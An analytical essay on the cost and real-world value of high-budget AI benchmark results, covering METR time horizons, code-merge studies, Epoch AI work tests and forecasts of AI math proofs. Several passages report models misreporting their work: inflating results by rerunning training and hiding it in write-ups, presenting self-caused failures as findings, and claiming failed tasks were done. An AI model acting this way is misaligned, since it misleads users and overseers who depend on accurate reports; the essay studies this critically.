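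Suppose a model solves half of the two-hour tasks it tries, at $2 each, and also a few eight-hour tasks at $40 each. Without the eight-hour successes, its fitted horizon would fall below two hours. Keeping them requires a budget of at least $40 per task. Ord's method divides that $40 by the two-hour horizon and gives $20 an hour, although the model cost only $1 an hour on the two-hour tasks and $5 an hour on the eight-hour ones.

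In METR's data, GPT-5's median cost for a successful task of one to two hours was $1.29, but its time horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. The budget is the most a run can spend, and most runs cost far less.

The analyst applied a simplified version of Ord's method to a wider set of models with better price data and got $5 to $59 an hour. These figures are below an engineer's wage, and they are 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of the successful runs near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models can create or hide a trend. Ord's upward trend also depended largely on o3 and GPT-5, the two models whose prices METR had estimated from o1.

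Ord's figure is useful for deciding how large a budget to allow if you want the full time horizon that METR reports, but a company that runs thousands of tasks cares more about its average bill.

### How far to trust the 3%

The headline figure counts only successes, but a customer also pays for failures. At a model's 50% horizon, each success takes two attempts on average. If each attempt costs 3% of the human price, the total is 6%. If the failed attempt costs five times as much as the successful one, the total is 18%. When the analyst included failures, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were expensive, and barely changed for most other models.

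As with the contract drafts, checking the answers may cost more than running the model. If checking an answer takes a tenth of the time needed to do the task, checking two attempts adds 20% of the human price, for a total of about 26%. That is still a good saving, but most of it depends on how quickly people can spot a bad answer.

METR's tasks are unusually easy to check. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein gave this as one reason the organisation chose software tasks. He said a colleague would not call any of them messy, because an automatic scoring program decides whether the model has succeeded and the instructions state what to do. Figuring out what to do is often the hard part of work.

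In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated how much the 50% horizon depends on the type of task. For software engineering (SWE) tasks that the model can easily check itself and that need few new ideas, he put the horizon at about 20 times METR's measurement. For a random selection of tasks inside AI companies, he thought it was two or three times shorter than METR's. A model with a shorter horizon fails more often on tasks of any given length, so each success costs more, and someone has to find the failures.

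The cost estimates are also rough. METR's data gives only the total number of tokens in each run, so the analyst assumed that half were input, which the model reads, and half were output, which it writes. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that split averages $9 per million. If the totals include text that an agent rereads at each step, the true share of input could be much higher, and at 95% input the average would be $3.60. Providers also charge less for text the model has already processed. These errors would make the 3% too high, probably more so on long tasks, where agents reread more.

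An error in the human cost could bias the ratio in the other direction. METR measures how long some tasks take people and estimates the rest, including some of the hard ones. If it overestimates how long the hardest tasks take, the model will look cheaper relative to people than it is.

These problems could easily raise the ratio from 3% to 10% or 25%. They are much less likely to hide a rising trend, because the errors would have to grow several-fold from one generation of models to the next. The evidence from METR's tasks, at least up to early 2026, favours Greenblatt over Ord.

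A low ratio also leaves room to spend more. Going from 3% of the human cost to 100% means spending about 33 times as much, or five doublings. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so some customers may choose to spend more. This would add capability on top of METR's trend for a while, which is the one-time boost Greenblatt describes. Rein said in the same interview that METR's runs on longer tasks were at least ten times cheaper than a human expert, but he fully expected very long tasks to become expensive.

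### METR's expenditure horizon

Time horizons are based only on whether a model passes or fails, with no fixed limit on how much it may spend. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for tasks where both people and agents can keep improving a result by spending more. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents are more cost-effective than humans below that budget and less cost-effective above it.

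METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each record. From these, METR calculated that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

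METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of running experiments, to improve a March 2026 training speed record of about 86 seconds. Timings vary from run to run, so METR retested the solutions. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, which gave them an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster.

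Paying a person for the same 1.5% would have cost about $3,750. If the full $10,000 is counted, the Opus run cost about 2.7 times as much as a person, compared with 3% as much on METR's time-horizon tasks. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of the Opus speedup, and counting only those changes raises the ratio to about 4.4. Some of the rejected changes were brittle tricks, such as stopping training at the first check that reached the target.

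METR explains the steep fall in returns with an apple-picking model. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement finds those quickly and cheaply, and further spending then adds little. This is why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. People start more slowly, but they can reach improvements that the agent can't.

The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

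| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true cost of the human work is probably above $2,500. One contributor estimated that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or roughly 28 hours for each of his 18 records. METR had counted an average of 24 hours per record from its interviews, so including the extra time would about double the cost of his work and lengthen the agents' time horizons.

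The agents also started from a record that already included some AI-written improvements, which left fewer easy gains. But nobody outside the companies knows whether the models had trained on this contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and their successors are now on sale, so the dollar figures are probably out of date. METR expects agents to eventually beat people at every budget, at which point the expenditure horizon will no longer exist.

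### Which results are likely to stay expensive

Most work with a clear finishing point should stay affordable once a model can do it reliably. Even o3's $350 an hour, the highest figure in Ord's analysis, would fall to the $120 an hour of an engineer in about eight months if prices fell fivefold a year. Accounting for o3 failing half the time, it would take about 13 months.

The frontier cost is more likely to stay high on hard problems with a good checker, because a model can usefully keep searching long after its returns have fallen. For some easily checked work, Greenblatt guesses that eight times as much computing might double the time horizon. A person's cost would only double, so the ratio of the model's cost to the person's would quadruple with each doubling of the horizon. If the model started at 3% of a person's cost, it would cost as much as the person after about two and a half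 doublings, when its horizon was nearly six times as long. A developer who wants a famous result may spend well beyond that point.

Greenblatt suspects that something similar helped AI systems reach gold-medal level in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He thinks some of the key advances were ways to make good use of much more computing relative to human cost, though he gives no figures. OpenAI went much further in this direction when it spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem. The cost of that result can't be compared with the cost of human work, because no person had solved the problem.

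Once a high-budget result exists, the cost of matching it can fall quickly, but developers will probably spend the savings on harder problems. The newest results could therefore remain too expensive for ordinary customers for years, even as last year's become cheap.

Research that needs expensive experiments may stay costly for longer, because cheaper tokens reduce only a small part of the cost. In most of METR's speedrun attempts, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. If experiments account for $8,000 of a $10,000 run, free tokens would save only $2,000. The cost of the experiments falls only as fast as the price of computing on AI chips, which drops much more slowly than the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score.

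The cost could fall faster if models learned to choose their experiments better. METR thinks its agents ran many experiments inefficiently, partly because they had 32 chips constantly available. The two NanoGPT contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought models were improving much more slowly at this kind of judgement than in general ability, and were at least several years from matching the best human researchers at it.

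## What high-budget scores say about ordinary use

The argument's fifth premise is that the task stands for work people want done. If it doesn't, a falling price won't help, because a customer can buy the same score for a dollar and still not get the work. Conditions in a test differ from those in ordinary use in at least five ways:

| In the test | In ordinary use |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses the model, which may never go on sale | Customers get the model on sale |
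| The model can spend heavily on every task | Many people leave the effort setting at its default |
| A grader checks every answer | Often nobody does |
| The instructions state what counts as success | The request is loose and leaves things out |
| A wrong answer costs a point | A wrong answer can cost more than a right one earns |

### The o3 that customers got

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is the clearest case of a product that differed from its preview. On the ARC puzzles, ARC Prize measured 41% at the released model's low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, while the preview had scored 75.7% and 87.5%. OpenAI gave the released model less computing, tuned it for chat and other products, and did not train it directly on the puzzles. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects.

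The high setting has no official score because it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, close to the preview's results, but those puzzles were probably easier than the rest. ARC Prize found that the earliest answers returned were the most accurate, and that weaker settings also did worse on the missing puzzles. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives a score of about 30%. On puzzles that both the medium and high settings solved, high used more tokens to reach the same answer.

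The released o3 was still a big advance, since ARC Prize estimated that models that write a single chain of reasoning usually score no higher than about 30%. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the preview's best score within a year, so the December 2024 result was a fairly good guide to what people could buy a year later, though a poor one to what they could buy after four months.

People often have little reason to pay for the strongest model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Anthropic's top public model, Claude Fable 5.2, is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is better on difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that many tasks don't justify Fable 5.2's price. They therefore left industries such as government and real estate out of their benchmark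 and kept fields like chip design, cybersecurity and biology, where they expect the best models to matter most. A high-budget score in one of those fields is more likely to interest a paying customer than the same score on routine office work.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, grades a model's code change by running automated tests. Real projects have a stricter filter, in which the people who maintain the code decide whether to merge a change into the main version.

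In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failures to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they did so on only one of 27 issues.

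The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or with their projects' past decisions, so METR divided the AI merge rates by 68% before comparing them with the test scores. The merge rates were still about 24 percentage points lower on average. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR's averages imply that, before the adjustment, maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI changes that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

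The 68% is based on 47 changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's trend lines don't account for this uncertainty. The gap would be between 17 and 30 points across that range, so it is real, but its size is not well known. The evidence for METR's suggestion that the gap is widening is much weaker. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when only models that led the field at release are included.

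Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which better instructions could probably fix. In more serious cases, the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests. METR made the maintainers' standard easier than usual in one respect by telling them to ignore whether the author had added proper tests.

The comparison is also unfair to the models because each had one try, while a human developer can revise a change that gets sent back. METR therefore claims only that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues on its own, not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

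An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), pointed the same way. It compared automated tests with manual review on 18 issues from two software projects. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet METR's trial with open-source developers had found that AI tools slowed them down on work that included many hour-long tasks. To explain this, METR proposed that models do much better on work a program can grade, and that people often give them work a program can't grade.

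Models have improved much since. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports a SWE-bench score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which is nearly the maximum. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding competence. His evidence is that most people he meets at the leading labs and around Silicon Valley now write all their code through AI systems, and increasingly use AI to write tests and check the code too.

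This is good evidence that the models are useful, but not that their first drafts would pass review. A model whose first version is acceptable 40% of the time is very useful to a programmer who can ask for a second. METR has not repeated the merge study on 2026 models. A repeat would probably show a higher merge rate, and it could show whether that rate had risen as fast as the score.

### Epoch AI's own work

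Epoch AI has tested models on work that it pays people to do. It had already argued in *How close is AI to taking my job?* that complex benchmarks are the wrong tool for predicting when AI can do a job. Its example was OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped build.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task's rubric lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task to a model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

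The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that needs judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only its write-up.

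Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a customer comparing benchmark scores could not have seen this difference.

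The finding that no model passed any task sounds worse than it is. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removes each task that models master, models will always fail the remaining tasks. The set is also small, and all the tasks come from one research organisation whose own staff set the standard. The scores don't measure how much time an employee would save by starting from an output that meets 82% of the rubric.

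### Three thousand GPU-hours on one research question

Another Epoch AI test bears more directly on high-budget results because it gave the models a large budget. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning method as good as a recently published one. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, were each told to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time and no internet access.

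On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded improvements that came from gaming the score, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is the flawed-checker problem from the discussion of selection, because each model was checking its own results. A larger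 budget would have allowed more reruns and therefore produced a more impressive false result.

Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still fell short of its score. GPT-6 Astra came closest, using a partial reimplementation that it did not credit. Epoch AI concluded that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

The 15% figure calls for caution because the human benchmark is a published paper, and researchers publish the projects that worked. A person who started from the same baseline with the same 3,000 hours might well have found nothing either, and Epoch AI's comparison doesn't include such a person. The test does show that, on this problem, a budget of thousands of dollars did not make up for the lack of a good idea, and that a user would have had to check everything. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI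 research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but fall short on open-ended ones.

### When nobody checks

The misleading write-ups matter a lot for ordinary use because many users rely on the model to tell them whether it succeeded. Zapier, which sells tools for automating office work, publishes the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which tests whether models can complete whole workflows across several apps. A model passes only if every check on the final state of those apps succeeds. In one analysis, Claude Opus had reported the task done in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

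Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks and reports success on those and on 80% of its failures. It will report 92 tasks done, and 32 of those reports, or 35%, will be wrong. A benchmark would accurately score the model at 60%, but a user would see 92 reported successes and have to find out which 32 are false.

Checking all 92 may take most of the time that automation was supposed to save. If the model had flagged all 40 failures, the user could have done those tasks by hand and used the rest without checking. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Spending more on each task raises the share of successes but may not make checking easier, because the remaining failures are the hard ones, which may also be the hardest for the user to spot.

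### Scores that understate the model

This suggests discounting a high-budget score before applying it to ordinary work. But many published scores come from small budgets, and these can understate how well a model performs in ordinary use.

Joel Becker, of METR, had suggested the merge study. He and a co-author later made the opposite complaint in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. They say that a model has had adequate labour when it can spend until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would have. By that standard many benchmarks allow too little:

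- On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours with one AI chip to improve a base model by further training. Several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.
- On PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. People with doctoral-level training scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long.
- On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, a person would need a few hours for each, worth hundreds of dollars. Agents spend a few dollars at most.

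Becker and his co-author think recent models given a comparable budget might do much better on WeirdML, and might even max it out, but nobody had tested this. Their best evidence comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. Results there kept improving as METR's staff gave the models more attempts, though the staff had expected scores to level off because the models of the time, such as o1-preview, seemed so clumsy.

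A single attempt at RE-Bench does usually level off, as the paper acknowledges. The rise comes from making more attempts and keeping the best, which works because the agent can see its score as it goes. Like most gains from repeated attempts, this one depends on having a good way to pick the best attempt. The result supports the claim that scores are too low on tasks where the model can measure its own progress, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. Brown argues more broadly that a single score doesn't show what a model can do, because longer reasoning, supporting software and teams of agents now raise performance so much.

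METR's merge study is compatible with the claim that models should get larger budgets. A single attempt with no reviewer comments is also a small budget, and a model that could respond to the maintainers' objections would probably have more of its changes accepted. But the extra budget would include the maintainers' time, and lower token prices don't reduce the cost of that time.

There is some direct evidence that people get better results from better models on measurable work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, but it measured what a person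 and a model achieved together, which most benchmarks don't. As with RE-Bench, the results are easy to measure, since anyone can time a script.

### When a high-budget score carries over

Whether a high-budget result is useful to a customer depends on a few quantities, most of which a benchmark leaves out. As before, let c be the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the chance that it is right. Let V be the value of a right answer, m the chance that the check misses a wrong one, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If the check never rejects a right answer, an attempt is worth paying for when

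pV > c + v + (1 − p)mL

The left side is the average gain from an attempt, and the right side is its average cost, including the damage from wrong answers that pass the check. If the check catches every wrong answer, the last term disappears and the condition becomes V > (c + v)/p, so a right answer has to be worth more than the expected cost of getting one.

A test usually reports p and sometimes c, but both change with a different product or a lower effort setting. A loosely stated task lowers p and makes checking harder, because the checker also has to work out what the user wanted. If nobody checks, v is zero and m is 100%.

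The invented cases below show how much the other quantities matter.

| Task | V | p | c | v | m | L | Average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a large program in another language, with thorough tests | $1,000,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 | 5% | $1,000,000 | +$40,000 |
| Finding a new research method | $50,000 | 2% | $8,000 | $1,000 | 20% | $20,000 | −$11,920 |
| Deciding refund requests, unchecked | $5 | 95% | $0.10 | $0 | 100% | $200 | −$5.35 |
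| The same, with a more reliable model | $5 | 99% | $0.10 | $0 | 100% | $200 | +$2.85 |

The rewrite is worth paying for even though it costs $100,000 and fails four times out of five, because success is worth a great deal and the company can check the new program against the old one. Becker and his co-author name large software projects that divide into parts as a good use for more tokens. Dividing the work also reduces the cost of failure, because a company can test each part as it arrives and stop paying early if the parts keep failing.

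The refund system loses money at 95% accuracy, which would be an excellent score on most benchmarks, and the price of the model accounts for almost none of the loss. Even if the model were free, the system would lose $5.25 per request. It breaks even at about 97.6% accuracy. A high-budget result that raised accuracy from 76% to 88% would still leave this customer losing money, while an improvement from 96% to 98% at the ordinary price would turn a loss into a profit.

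## What such results should change in forecasts

People often forecast that AI "will do" some job by a certain year without explaining what would count. The refund system in the last example could score well on tests for years before a company would be wise to use it. A forecast about any kind of work can refer to at least three dates:

- First success is when some system does the task once, at any price.
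- Cost parity is when a model does it for what a person would charge, including failed attempts and checking.
- Routine use is when people normally give the task to a model.

Forecasters often merge these dates, but a high-budget result is much better evidence for some than for others.

| Date | What it requires | What a high-budget result contributes |
|---|---|---|
| First success | The system solved the task, and the success was genuine | Settles the question |
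| Cost parity | The success is also repeatable, users can pick out the right answers, and the price falls far enough | A starting price, from which to estimate the wait |
| Routine use | All five premises hold, and customers and regulators go along | Weak evidence |

AI first succeeded on the ARC puzzles in December 2024, scoring 87.5%, and reached cost parity about 14 months later, but it will never be used routinely to solve them because nobody needs them solved. For theorems, the dates of first success, cost parity and routine use can almost coincide.

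Routine use usually takes longest because it depends on people outside the AI companies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster expects adoption in one area to lag behind AI capabilities because companies have to go from city to city and deal with one regulation after another.

The wording of a forecasting question can change the forecast by years. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected someone to solve the next Millennium problem in September 2031. They expected a solution by an AI "operating independently", published in a peer-reviewed journal, in June 2035. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof meets the first description, but it may not meet the second because OpenAI staff steered the agents.

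### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change a forecast. A belief of 30% has odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. A forecaster multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to the claim that models will do a certain kind of task at ordinary prices within two years. A developer then names one hard task of this kind in advance, states the budget and succeeds. If this success had a 60% chance when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3. The forecaster's odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, which is a probability of 56%.

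Now suppose the developer announces a success without disclosing the budget or the number of tries. It may have tried eight such tasks and announced one that worked. If each task again has a 60% chance of success when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% if the claim is true and 83% if it is false. The ratio of these chances is only 1.2, so the announcement raises the belief to only 34%.

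| What the forecaster sees | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one task named in advance | 3 | 56% |
| Success after one try or eight, each equally likely | 1.55 | 40% |
| Success after eight tries | 1.2 | 34% |
| Failure on one task named in advance | 0.5 | 18% |

A forecaster who would go up to 56% after a success (first row) has to go down to 18% after a failure (last row). Developers seldom announce failures, so someone who updates only on announcements and treats each one as a fair test will become increasingly overoptimistic.

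The ratio also depends on how far the price has to fall. At the rates estimated earlier, prices fall 5- to 13-fold a year, or 25- to 169-fold in two years, so a success at 20 times the ordinary price is strong evidence for the claim. A success at 100,000 times the ordinary price could easily happen even if the claim is false, so its ratio is close to 1. The ratio is lower if the test used a selector that customers lack, such as an answer key.

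Related successes are weaker evidence than independent ones. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a forecaster's probability from 30% to 79%. If both come from the same model on similar problems, the second was likely once the first had happened, so it should raise the probability much less.

### Trend lines that mix budgets

Many forecasts extend a trend instead of updating on single results, and the trend also depends on the budget. AISI measured this dependence on its narrow hacking tasks. It used a time horizon at an 80% chance of success, which is shorter than METR's 50% horizon would be for the same model and tasks.

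The horizon at the current frontier is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had previously estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A 60% steeper slope would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

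Comparing models at different budgets distorts the trend much more. AISI gives the horizon of another recent model as about 40 minutes at the smaller budget and 4 hours at the larger one. Suppose it came out six months before the current frontier:

| Budget for the earlier model | Budget for the later model | Change in horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 40 minutes to 2 hours | 3.8 months |
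| 50 million | 50 million | 4 hours to 14 hours | 3.3 months |
| 2.5 million | 50 million | 40 minutes to 14 hours | 1.4 months |
| 50 million | 2.5 million | 4 hours to 2 hours | None, because the horizon shrinks |

A developer who runs a new model at a generous budget and compares its score with an old published one gets the result in the third row, even if every reported number is correct. Forecasters should therefore measure trends only from results obtained at matched budgets.

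Keeping the same small budget for years causes a different problem, because models run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that its simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models it tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A forecaster who saw only results at 2.5 million tokens would still have been predicting when a model would first succeed, after one already had.

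The right budget for an evaluation depends on whether the forecast is about when AI will first succeed at a task, when it will match human cost, or when it will be in routine use. For first success, evaluators should spend until scores stop rising. For cost parity, they should allow each model the same share of what a person would cost, as in the affordable time horizon from METR's data. For routine use, the default settings of the product on sale are more informative. Because a trend describes an average, forecasters should also be less confident about a particular task than the trend line suggests. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

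### What forecasters expected of the Riemann hypothesis

When the Riemann hypothesis would be solved was about as clear a question about a first success as forecasters get, and their estimates were off by years. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that Metaculus's central estimate for a solution was in 2035 only days before Alpöge's announcement on 20 November. Mowshowitz gives the same year and adds that the estimate was in the 2040s as late as July.

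Other forecasters did no better. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A year earlier, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had surveyed 339 experts from industry, academia and policy about the full set of Millennium problems.

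| When | Who | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 21 forecasters on Metaculus | When will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | December 2059 |
| November 2025 | Expert panel, median | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040? | 60% |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | When will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | The 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | When might an AI-assisted proof of it come? | 2050 |
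| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters | Will anyone solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026? | 10% |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | When will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | 2035 |

A forecast with a central date of 2035 still leaves some chance of an earlier solution. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 8% for the next year and 1% for any six weeks. The forecast was also partly out of date because, as Mowshowitz notes, many Metaculus users do not keep updating their numbers. He assumes they really expected a solution somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

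The long dates had a reasonable basis in history. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that about half of notable conjectures remain open after 100 years, and that the chance of a solution in any given year doesn't seem to grow with age. That works out at 0.7% a year, or 0.08% for any 40 days. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it gave 0.05%, slightly lower than this historical rate, which doesn't account for AI. Claude also called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

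### Whether earlier results should have moved them

The pre-AI history of mathematical results became a poor guide for forecasts during 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people mocked leading models for unreliable multiplication a few years ago, and that the headline news in mid-2025 was gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Within the next year and a half, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. The post dates from 2 December, after the Riemann proof, so it has the benefit of hindsight. To judge the forecasters fairly, we have to consider how much evidence each result provided when it appeared.

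OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May should have changed forecasts about AI and the Riemann hypothesis only slightly. OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried, and the conjecture was one of Erdős's, a favourable source of problems for AI. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, and that mathematicians were examining what made these problems unusual. At that point, a forecaster could reasonably doubt that the successes would extend to a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

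The Navier–Stokes proof in September was much stronger but mixed evidence. It showed that AI could solve a Millennium problem with a very large budget, which Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts at $10 million or more. But OpenAI had also started agents on the other open Millennium problems, and it announced no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters should have raised their estimates after the success while giving some weight to the failure.

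By far the strongest evidence came on 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, or 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The solved problems covered most broad areas of mathematics, and 90 of them were among the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to affect the conclusion. Williams counts 706 results and Häggström 722 manuscripts, so the 9% depends on what one counts.

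This release had most of what the May announcement lacked. OpenAI disclosed the number of tries, and the results were too varied to attribute to one lucky type of problem. They were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed tries cost the same, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

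Some of the evidence also bore directly on the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström mentions that the release included a result on a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced the same day.

By mid-October, a well-informed forecaster should have expected a proof before 2035. Suppose someone gave 15% to a proof by the end of 2028 and thought the October release was five times as likely if that forecast was true than if it was false. The release should have raised their probability to 47% and moved their central date to around 2029, so a proof six weeks later would still have surprised them. The forecasters' date was several years too late, but this mistake is much more forgivable than the gap between 2035 and 2026 suggests.

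The reaction to the proof may have been too strong. According to Mowshowitz, within a week of the announcement a prediction market's price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Justifying that rise would require evidence more than 19 times as likely if the problem will be resolved before 2028 as if it won't. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks the earlier price was too low. He also thinks the same market's odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 make no sense, which suggests that few people were trading carefully.

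### Easily checked work is a poor guide to the rest

Williams suggests that the intelligence required for Riemann may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, draws a much more alarming conclusion from the proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting its methods to extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky thinks includes making AI better at building AI.

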